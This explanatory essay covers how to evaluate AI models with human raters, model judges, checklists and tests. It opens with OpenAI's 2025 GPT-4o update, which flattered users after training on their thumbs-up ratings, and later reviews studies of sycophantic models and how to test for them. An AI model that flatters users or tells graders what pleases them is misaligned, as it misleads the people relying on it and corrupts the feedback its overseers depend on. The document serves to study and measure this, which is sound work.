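On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

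In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and models can learn to give answers that please whoever grades them.

Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and ratings and behaviour from a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but their concerns were more about tone and style, and they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. Despite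 the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

The problem became clear over the next two days. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early and comment on them. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative and user tests looked good.

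The users' ratings probably accurately recorded what users liked. But each user saw only their own conversations, so they couldn't tell that the model flattered everyone. The ratings also came too early. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

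One case can't establish that testers' unease should outweigh good ratings. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had the same feeling about updates that turned out to be harmless. The account also comes from the company itself, without figures, and the company calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It is safer to conclude that vague unease should lead to a specific test before release. Testers who think a model seems off could write down what they expect it to do wrong, and someone could then check.

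### How people rate flattery

Experiments since then have mostly found that people like sycophantic answers, within limits. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Even so, participants across the experiments rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the sycophantic model more.

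Some of these participants may have been in the right, since the researchers had only one side of each conflict. The other two experiments avoided this problem by using dilemmas in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects were larger. All three experiments measured what people intended to do just after reading the answers or talking to the model, and the researchers didn't check whether they apologised.

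In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic model 54.6% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

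In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had a simulated user repeatedly challenge its answers to factual questions. The model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree as much as possible. About 400 people then either discussed policy questions with one version or got its feedback on their emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The quality of their final emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

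These participants had little chance to notice the difference in accuracy, because the researchers had measured it on other questions and each person used only one version. A blunter tone may also have lowered their ratings. Testing an equally accurate but more tactful version would help show whether people dislike being corrected or just dislike the tone.

Strong flattery didn't earn higher ratings than the model's ordinary behaviour in this study. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found something similar with answers that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings rose as answers became moderately supportive and fell once the flattery was obvious. Raters should therefore catch obvious flattery, but they are much less likely to mark down a model that is slightly too agreeable, and training on their ratings would push a model towards being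 slightly too agreeable.

### Paired prompts

The most direct test for sycophancy is to send a model two prompts that differ only in what the user thinks, and compare the answers. Naveed and Fain describe several versions from earlier research. The user may say they like or dislike an argument, or that they did or didn't write it. In another version, each person in a conflict tells their own side, and a model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong has contradicted itself.

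Suppose an evaluator has 100 yes-or-no questions on which informed people disagree, and sends each one to the model twice, once from a user who says the answer is yes and once from a user who says it is no. The model agrees with both users on 30 questions. Some of this could be random variation, so the evaluator also sends each question twice without any opinion. If the model's answer changes on 6 questions, about 3 of those changes would have matched the users' opinions by chance. The stated opinion therefore seems to explain about 27 of the 30.

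Without pairs, agreement rates are easy to misread. In one of Naveed and Fain's tests, the model with no special instructions agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time. If the views were evenly divided between two sides, a model that ignored them would still agree half the time. The agreement rate would then be *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, where *s* is the share of questions on which the model follows the user. A rate of 71.7% means that *s* is about 43%. For the version told to put accuracy first, which agreed 54.8% of the time, *s* is about 10%.

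When the answers are open-ended, such as comments on a poem, human raters have to judge how favourable each one is. They shouldn't see what the user said about the poem, and an editor should remove clues such as "your poem" from the answers. Different raters should score the two answers in a pair, so that nobody tries to make the scores match.

The evaluator must also change only the user's opinion and keep the facts the same, because new facts can justify a different answer. If a user adds that the patient is allergic to penicillin, the advice should change. Some models keep their answer after the first objection but change it after later ones, so the test should include a few rounds in which the user objects without offering a new argument.

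A model can still pass by flattering everyone equally. If it praises a bad poem whether or not the user wrote it, the two answers match. The evaluator can catch this by including work with known faults, such as a business plan whose costs exceed its income every year, and checking whether the model mentions those faults.

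## Choosing raters and combining their judgements

Adding raters is the usual remedy when scores disagree, and Martynov and colleagues suggest it for the criteria that POLLUX annotators found hardest. It works well when raters make random errors that differ from person to person. But adding raters can't make up for evidence that they all lack, and a majority vote will still be wrong if most of them make the same mistake.

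### What averaging gains

Suppose a share *r* of the variance in single scores comes from differences between answers that all raters see alike, and the rest is noise. Averaging the scores of *k* raters divides the noise by *k*, so the reliability of the average is

*R* = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. If *r* is 0.3, averaging three raters' scores gives a reliability of 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56. Five raters give 0.68, nine give 0.79, and ten give 0.81. If a clearer rubric raised *r* to 0.6, passing 0.8 would take three raters instead of ten.

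The formula predicts the reliability of averaged real ratings well. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) had crowdworkers rate the similarity of 353 word pairs in two rounds, with 13 ratings per pair in each round. Single ratings from the two rounds agreed at 0.574, and averages of 13 agreed at 0.940, close to the formula's prediction of 0.946. They recommend publishing both figures, because the first measures how consistently people rate and the second measures how repeatable the averages are. They know of no such formula for majority votes.

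The formula assumes that added raters are interchangeable with the existing ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies it to a mixed group of model judges and therefore treats the result as an upper bound.

A high *R* also doesn't mean the average measures the right thing. Suppose 20% of the variance in scores for depth reflects real depth, 10% reflects a liking for length that all raters share, and 70% is noise. Then *r* is still 0.3, and ten raters still reach a reliability of 0.81. But if length and depth are unrelated, the average of ten raters correlates only 0.74 with real depth, and adding more raters can't raise that above 0.82.

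Whether each answer needs ten raters depends on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to pick out the bad answers needs a reliable score for each one. Comparing two models' averages takes fewer raters per answer, because noise also averages out across answers. Suppose the evaluator can collect 1,000 ratings per model, *r* is 0.3 and scores have a standard deviation of 1. With five raters on each of 200 answers, the standard error of a model's average is √((0.3 + 0.7/5)/200), or about 0.047. With one rater on each of 1,000 answers, it is √(1/1,000), or about 0.032. Using one rater per answer is better if extra answers cost little and every rater scores both models equally often.

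Adding raters is also a poor way to make up for a vague rubric. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human raters reached a kappa of only 0.17 on 90 items, partly because the instructions didn't define when a question counted as "substantially resolved". If that kappa is treated as *r*, the formula gives 20 as the number of raters needed to reach 0.8. The researchers instead plan to use fewer labels, with conditions that raters can check, and to measure human agreement again before relying on the ratings.

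### When a majority vote hurts

Voting on yes-or-no questions can make errors more common. Suppose five raters check a false claim, and each independently misses it with probability 0.3. The majority misses it if at least three raters do, which has a probability of

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16.

The vote roughly halves the miss rate. But if each rater misses the claim with probability 0.6, the same calculation gives a miss rate of 0.68 for the vote, which is worse than a single rater. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues described earlier, crowdworkers missed about four fifths of the faulty answers written in the models' usual tone. If five such raters erred independently, a majority vote would miss 94% of those answers.

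The evaluator can lower the number of votes needed to flag a claim. The table assumes that each of the five raters catches 40% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones.

| Flags needed | False claims missed | Sound claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 8% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 34% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 1% |

If someone will check every flagged claim against a source, one rater's flag should be enough, because a false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary check. Martynov and colleagues used a similar rule for critical violations, such as text in the wrong language, and discarded the scores wherever even one rater had reported a violation.

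These calculations fail if raters share a misconception. Suppose a quarter of the false claims repeat something that all five raters believe, and each rater misses one in 15 of the others. Each rater still misses 30% overall, but the majority misses 25% instead of 16%. A hundred raters with the same belief would do no better. Raters who have different training or search different sources are less likely to make the same mistakes.

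### How POLLUX divided the work

Martynov and colleagues assigned between two and five raters to each criterion.

| Criteria | Raters per answer | Who rated |
|---|---|---|
| Critical violations | 5 | Crowd and experts |
| Usefulness, general impression | 5 | Crowd and experts |
| Repetition, naturalness, formatting | 3 | Crowd |
| Literacy, speech errors | 2 | Editors |
| Creativity, depth, working code and other specialised criteria | 2 | Experts in the field |

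Usefulness and general impression had five raters because both were considered extremely subjective. The specialised criteria, including creativity and depth, had only two, the fewest, because there weren't enough experts. Yet agreement on creativity and depth was about as low as on usefulness. If *r* is 0.3 for all three, two raters reach a reliability of 0.46 and five reach 0.68, so a single answer's score for creativity is considerably less reliable than its score for usefulness.

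In about 15,300 cases, nearly a tenth of all the criteria scored, two raters disagreed and there was no third rater to decide between them. Martynov and colleagues kept these scores and report that removing them does not change the ranking of the models. This fits the calculation above, since errors in single scores matter much less for a ranking based on thousands of answers.

The entry exam described earlier was one reason for the shortage of experts. When a candidate's score differed from the supervisor's reference score, the supervisor read the candidate's comments to see how serious the difference was. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, used a similar test with 100 samples that experts had already labelled. Such exams make sense for literacy, where the supervisor can point to a rule. For creativity, they also exclude people whose taste differs from the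 supervisor's, which raises agreement without making the scores more valid.

Each score, with its written reason, took 3.1 minutes on average. The raters worked for 24,447 hours and earned $262,316, or about $23 for each of the 11,500 answers. Adding one more rater for every criterion would have taken about 8,200 more hours and cost nearly $90,000 more. It would have been cheaper to use one rater for repetition, where raters rarely disagreed, and spend the savings on more experts for creativity and depth, if the researchers could have found them.

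### Experts and crowdworkers

Machine translation research offers an unusually detailed comparison of experts and crowdworkers. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated translations from WMT, an annual translation competition. For each of two language pairs, six professional translators marked the errors in ten translations of the same texts, including some by humans. For Chinese to English, the competition had used crowdworkers, whose ranking correlated negatively with the professionals'. The crowdworkers had ranked a human translation last of nine, while the professionals ranked it second of ten.

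The crowdworkers were also at a disadvantage because they compared each translation with another translation instead of the Chinese original, and gave a single score instead of marking errors. For a fairer test, Freitag and colleagues had crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals use the same scale from 0 to 6. For English to German, the crowd's average scores for the ten translations ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Both groups put the same two human translations first. But the crowd ranked a third human translation, which linguists had worded as freely as possible, below two machine translations, while the professionals ranked it above all the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate. Hiring more crowdworkers would not have removed this preference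 from the scores.

Professional translators also differ in how strictly they rate. For Chinese to English, the strictest gave 26% more penalty points than average and the most lenient gave 29% fewer. It therefore helps to have the same person rate every system's version of a text, as Freitag and colleagues did. They also found that rating a few sentences from each of many documents gave more accurate rankings than rating many sentences from a few documents. With one rating per sentence, they estimate that a good ranking takes 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

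The translation systems date from 2020, but crowdworkers also did worse in a recent study of text labelling. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave 165 American crowdworkers labelling tasks from 14 published papers. They consistently agreed with the papers' original coders less than those coders agreed with each other. Each task had only 20 texts, so the crowdworkers had little time to learn the rules, and the original coders may have been wrong in places. The study supports testing crowdworkers on a task before using them, but it doesn't show that they are bad at labelling in general.

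Evaluators who want scores based on professional standards need experts, while those who want to know how ordinary readers react should ask ordinary readers. In the study of empathy described earlier, crowdworkers gave higher scores than experts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers may have given credit for good intentions instead of judging the content of the message. Hiring more crowdworkers would not remove this difference.

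An evaluator can try both crowdworkers and experts in a pilot, on answers with planted errors. If crowdworkers find nearly as many errors as experts, they are the better choice because the same budget covers more answers. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a pool of translation raters made up of 35 experts, who passed an editing test and an interview, and 82 assessors, who received the same training materials but only had to pass a language test. With a pool like this, assessors could score most answers and send those with a possible serious error to an expert.

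### Weighting raters by their accuracy

Instead of treating all votes equally, an evaluator can give more weight to raters who make fewer errors. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate error rates without knowing the correct answers. It works as follows:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each answer's true grade.
2. Compare each rater's grades with these guesses and estimate how often the rater gives each grade to answers of each true grade.
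3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each true grade for every answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the true grade is *k* is proportional to

*π*ₖ × *C*₁(*k*, *l*₁) × *C*₂(*k*, *l*₂) × …,

where *π*ₖ is the share of answers with true grade *k*, *l*₁ is the grade the first rater gave, and *C*₁(*k*, *l*₁) is how often that rater gives this grade to answers whose true grade is *k*.

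Suppose 20% of claims are false and raters make errors independently. Rater A catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, while B and C each catch 30% and wrongly flag 10%. The probability that a claim is false and only A flags it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0784, and the probability that it is true and only A flags it is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0324. A claim that only A flags therefore has a 0.0784/0.1108, or 71%, probability of being false, although two of the three raters approved it. If B and C flag a claim and A doesn't, the probability that it is false is only 32%.

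The multiplication is valid only if raters' errors are independent given the true grade. Suppose A checks sources while B, C and D judge claims by how fluent they sound. The three make the same mistakes, so the first majority vote treats those mistakes as correct and A's correct flags as errors. The method may then give A the least weight.

Including some answers with known grades reduces this risk. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting error rates. *VGGSounder* (2025), a collection of labelled videos, held the known labels fixed throughout and gave its own experts a high weight from the start.

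Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that all answers with the same true grade are equally hard to judge. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative called GLAD, which estimates one difficulty for each answer and one ability for each rater. However, GLAD can't represent a rater who rarely flags sound claims but often misses false ones. *AGORA* (2026) includes a proof that if quality varies continuously instead of falling into grades, part of the error in Dawid and Skene's method remains no matter how many answers the raters score.

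Both methods need many scores from each rater. With three grades, Dawid and Skene's method has to estimate six error rates per rater, and 20 answers are too few to do that reliably. For a small evaluation, it is better to remove raters who do badly on items with known answers and average the scores from the rest.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

All these methods treat disagreement as something to remove, which makes sense if there is a correct score. If one rater knows that a drug dose is dangerous and another doesn't, preserving the second rater's judgement has no benefit. Some disagreement also comes from inattention, and an evaluator who preserves all disagreement will report careless ratings as real differences of opinion.

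Other researchers argue that combining scores destroys information about what people think. To preserve that information, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 Americans from a range of age and ethnic groups to rate the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

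Safety experts had also labelled the conversations, and the crowd's majority disagreed with them on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on the other 4%. Random error can hardly explain the gap with so many raters. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have recognised violations that others missed, or they may have had a stricter idea of safety.

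Raters may disagree for different reasons on different questions. They answered 16 safety questions per conversation in a median of about two minutes, which is too short to check facts, so some of the disagreement about misinformation is probably error. Disagreement about whether a joke is hateful is more likely to reflect different values. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere disagreement from mistakes and poor task design.

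*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends the argument for preserving disagreement to experts. It treats their differing judgements on subjective questions as part of what researchers should study. People who know a field well can still differ on what matters most in it, which was one reason the researchers in the TASTE study disagreed.

When preferences differ, the mix of raters can decide which model wins. Suppose 70% of users like model A's blunt tone and give it 4.5 out of 5, while the other 30% give it 2.5. Everyone gives model B 3.8. If the raters resemble the users, A wins 3.9 to 3.8. If half the raters come from each group, A averages 3.5 and B wins. Neither of A's averages shows that it would displease 30% of users.

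When raters disagree about factual accuracy, literacy or whether code works, it seems best to assume that someone has made an error and to settle the matter by checking. Much of the disagreement about creativity, tone and general impression is likely to reflect taste, and the evaluator should report it. Both error and taste can affect judgements of safety, usefulness and the quality of expert work. For these, the evaluator can show disagreeing raters the same evidence and have them score again. If a rater then changes their score, the disagreement was probably due to error. Raters who accept the same facts and still disagree probably have different priorities.

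### What to report besides the mean

For every criterion, the evaluator should publish how many answers received each grade and how often raters of the same answer disagreed. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) divides items into those with high, partial and low consensus and reports results for each group. Separate results are useful because a model may have a clear lead only on the items where raters agree.

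Results for different groups of users are worth reporting if each group has enough raters. Five raters per answer can be enough to estimate an average rating, but they reveal little about how opinion is divided. If 40% of users would call an answer offensive, the share of five raters who call it offensive has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and there is an 8% chance that none of them will. With 50 raters, the standard error is 7 points.

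*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used existing ratings to simulate comparisons between a model that matched human opinion and one with 30% of its ratings altered at random. When majority labels were used to compare the models on social media comments rated for toxicity, one rater per comment was enough to detect the difference. On the DICES conversations, measures that compared the full spread of ratings worked best with 40 to 100 raters per conversation. These measures could detect the difference with 1,000 ratings in total, which at 100 per conversation covers only ten conversations. However, the simulated faults affected all conversations alike, while real models often fail on particular topics, which ten conversations could easily miss.

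Evaluators should also publish each score with an anonymous code for the rater, because a strict rater is strict on every answer. In a test with 5,000 DICES ratings, Pandita and colleagues got a p-value of 0.019 when they ignored which rater gave each score, and 0.045 when they took it into account. Many public data sets leave out these codes, so nobody else can make this correction. A description of the raters is also useful, and *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a standard field for it.

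## Adding objective metrics and model judges

Adding raters doesn't help when they all lack the same evidence, but a computer can sometimes supply that evidence. An objective metric is a measure that a fixed procedure computes without relying on opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests. Evaluators can also have experts write a checklist in advance or have a language model score the outputs, although both methods depend more on judgement. Each of these methods measures only part of a quality that is hard to judge.

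| Supplement | What it can establish | What it leaves to raters |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof is valid | Whether the formal statement says what people think, and whether the proof explains anything |
| Unit tests | A program works in the tested cases | Other cases, readability, documentation |
| Expert checklist | An answer contains points or errors that an expert foresaw | Errors and good ideas that nobody foresaw |
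| Model judge | How well an answer fits a rubric, in another model's view | Facts the judge doesn't know, and context missing from the rubric |

### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computing with additions and multiplications that had been open since the late 1970s. Each proof came with a version for the proof checker Lean, so mathematicians don't have to search a long argument for one invalid step.

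Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose a model must prove that a program sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement. The statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. With a proof checker, raters only have to check the statement, which is easier and usually much faster than checking the proof.

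Mathematicians also want more from a proof than validity. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving major problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Lean accepts a valid proof even if nobody learns anything from it. An evaluator could test for understanding by giving specialists a week with a proof, then asking them to explain its main idea or apply its method to a related problem.

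### Tests and maintainers

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. METR's *Research Update* (2025) shows how much such tests can miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and considered none of them ready to add to the projects.

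One of the four that passed still had a fault in its core function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that each would take 26 minutes to fix on average, while the maintainers had averaged 1.3 hours doing the tasks themselves. Passing the tests therefore meant that much, but not all, of the work was done.

Four solutions are too few for a firm conclusion. Although the reviewers found none acceptable, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 53%. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers. Since then, four maintainers of three Python projects have reviewed 265 test-passing changes by models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. After an adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency, they would have rejected roughly half.

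The raw acceptance rate needs adjusting because the maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. Dividing by 0.68 turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. This assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad changes, the same raw rate would mean that about 41% of the changes were good, since (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) ≈ 0.41.

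Maintainers' everyday decisions are a less useful standard because maintainers often know or suspect that AI wrote the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers refuse to review AI-written code at all, and that most of the changes in the study were rejected without comment. Maintainers can also be lenient. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), developers accepted 73.5% of AI changes that reorganised existing code, and many of the accepted changes caused new warnings from code-checking software.

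Tests can also be too strict or too lenient. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a benchmark in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Before relying on tests, an evaluator should run them on an empty answer and on several correct solutions that work in different ways.

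### Physicians' checklists

No program can test whether medical advice is good, but a physician can list in advance what a good answer should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, does this for 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries developed its 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is a yes-or-no item worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples: an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The score is

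*S* = (points for all items that apply) / (sum of all positive points).

With a checklist, the grader only has to decide whether the answer contains certain things, not how good it is. This makes omissions much easier to notice. Agnoli and colleagues applied the checklists to the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. A reader without the checklist might have found many of them satisfactory.

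A checklist can penalise only the errors its author foresaw. When physicians had listed a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made it, but other false claims may have gone unpenalised. The checklists also didn't measure whether the summaries' sources supported what they said. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them, and citation support was unrelated to accuracy on the checklists. Checking the summaries claim by claim would find such faults.

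Even with penalties, a checklist's total score can hide dangerous advice, as claim-by-claim scores can. Suppose the positive items for a question total 20 points. An answer that earns 16 points but loses 8 for recommending the double dose of warfarin scores (16 − 8)/20, or 0.40. A brief, harmless answer that earns 8 points gets the same score.

Evaluators still disagree on yes-or-no items. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician verdicts on 34 general items that apply to many conversations. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they answered yes 77% of the time, they would often agree by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.36. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, with a kappa of 0.51. Raw agreement is nearly the same, but kappa is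 higher because the physicians answered yes and no about equally often. Their total scores for an answer still differed by an average of 0.235, a large gap when a perfect score is 1.

Better questions would remove a little of this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. But these problems explained only about 3% of the variation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, found that difficult cases often involved plausible answers that left important details implicit, such as when the patient should seek emergency care. An item should therefore specify whether an answer may imply the point or must state it outright.

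### Model judges

Having physicians check every new model against thousands of items would be expensive, so HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as a model judge. Agnoli and colleagues compared its verdicts with physicians' on 3,000 examples using macro-F1, which weights agreement on yes and no verdicts equally. If 77% of the correct verdicts were yes, a judge that always said yes would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against each other. The judge seems about as good as another physician at this narrow task, but neither score is very high.

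Rubrics with several grades leave the judge more to decide. Martynov and colleagues trained two judges to apply the POLLUX rubrics. The judges learned from DeepSeek-R1's scores and reasons for other models' answers to 26,000 synthetic prompts, not from the experts' scores. On kinds of tasks not seen in training, the larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, had an average rank correlation with the experts of 0.627, compared with 0.647 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.674 for GPT-4o. The smaller judge, with 7 billion parameters, reached 0.619, so better training scores would probably help more than a larger judge.

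These correlations are hard to interpret because they seem to pool all the criteria. Suppose each answer gets 16 scores. Two are for major violations, and everyone gives 0 for "no violation" on both. On the other 14, the experts give 1 and 2 equally often. A judge that always gave 0 on the first two and 2 on the rest, without reading the answer, would reach a rank correlation of 0.63 with the experts. The POLLUX judges probably did better, but only correlations within each criterion can show that.

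Martynov and colleagues also report each judge's mean absolute error on each criterion, the average distance between its score and the experts'. A small error can be misleading too. If 95% of answers deserve a 2 for repetition and the rest a 0, a judge that always gives 2 has an error of only 0.1. If grades of 0, 1 and 2 are equally common for creativity, a judge that always gives 1 has an error of 0.67, the lowest possible for a constant score. An evaluator should therefore compare a judge's error on each criterion with that of the best constant score.

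Unreliable expert scores also lower the correlation. If the experts' average has reliability *R*, a judge that perfectly measured what the experts' scores have in common would correlate with that average at only √*R*. In the earlier creativity example, two raters reached a reliability of 0.46, which makes the limit 0.68. A judge with a correlation of 0.67 on creativity could be almost perfect, or it could favor long answers as the experts do.

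A judge may also favour one model. These correlations can't show that, because Martynov and colleagues calculated them separately for each model they evaluated. If a judge added 0.3 to every score for one model, the judge's correlation with the experts would stay the same, but that model might move to the top of the ranking.

### Whether judges fail where people do

Model judges seem to have trouble with several of the criteria that people find hard. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses a separate model judge for each kind of failure. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that the judge for shallow answers initially flagged 54.7% of test cases, and the one for factual errors flagged 1.9%. Almost all the judges' flags were false alarms. Most models also did little better than chance on the research proposals in the TASTE study.

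People can still be better than models at hard judgements. In METR's tests of November 2026, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of health advice in Rwanda, attributes the gap between people and model judges mainly to clinical knowledge of the local context, which the rubric didn't contain. The researchers think adding local guidelines to the judge's instructions might narrow the gap.

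Model judges vary in how well they assess factual accuracy. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' final verdicts on 95.9% of 197 HealthBench items. A GPT-based judge that looked for invented medical claims was only 81.9% accurate, with a kappa of 0.64, and a Claude-based judge had a kappa of 0.37. Finding an unlisted error is harder than checking for a listed one, for models as well as people. But in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI fact-checker, which could search the web, was more accurate than unaided crowdworkers. Access to evidence probably matters more here than whether the judge is a person or a model.

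Model judges may also reward text that looks familiar. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, compared judges' scores with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For criteria about the quality of the text itself, perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.51, while the scores the models gave when prompted correlated at 0.44. The paper also found that naming the criterion raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings from 0.414 to 0.468, but adding a full definition and a description of each grade raised it only to 0.469. Newer models may follow rubrics better. But a judge that rewards familiar text would be a poor judge of creativity, where stock phrases should lower the score.

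An evaluator can test whether a judge shares the raters' weaknesses by giving both the same planted errors and counting the errors that neither catches. This count is more useful than either detection rate alone because it shows how much the raters add to the judge. Suppose raters catch 9 of 30 factual errors and the judge catches 21. If they miss errors independently, about 6 errors will go undetected, so the raters add about 3 to what the judge finds. If the raters miss every error that the judge misses, 9 will go undetected and the raters add nothing.

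### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for deciding whether a model can replace human raters. At least three people and the model score the same 50 to 100 examples. The evaluator then follows these steps:

1. Set one person aside.
2. For each example, see whether the model's score or that person's score is closer to the scores of the remaining people. A tie counts in favour of both.
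3. Calculate the share of examples on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model.
4. Repeat this for each person.

The model beats a person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for how much cheaper the model is. It passes if it beats at least half of the people. Calderon and colleagues tried six models, each with several prompting methods. On nine of ten data sets, at least one model passed with at least one method. Some may have passed by luck because each model had several chances, so an evaluator who chooses a judge this way should confirm the result on new examples.

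This test is better than asking whether a correlation of 0.6 is high enough, because it compares the model with the people it would replace. But it takes those people's scores as the standard. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a factual error, and three raters all catch the same four and approve everything else. A judge that finds all 20 errors agrees with the raters on only 84% of answers, compared with 100% for the person set aside, so it fails if the test allows a gap of 10 percentage points. A judge that approves every answer passes, because it agrees with the raters on 96%.

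Calderon and colleagues suggest a version of their test for rare labels, which might catch the second judge. They also suggest a version that compares the model with a single expert, which would help the first judge if the expert had checked the facts. For criteria that people judge badly, an evaluator should test a model judge on planted errors and on claims checked against sources.

### Why most alarms can be false

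A judge can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Let *p* be the share of answers that fail, *s* the share of failures the judge catches and *f* the share of sound answers it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right, called precision, is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

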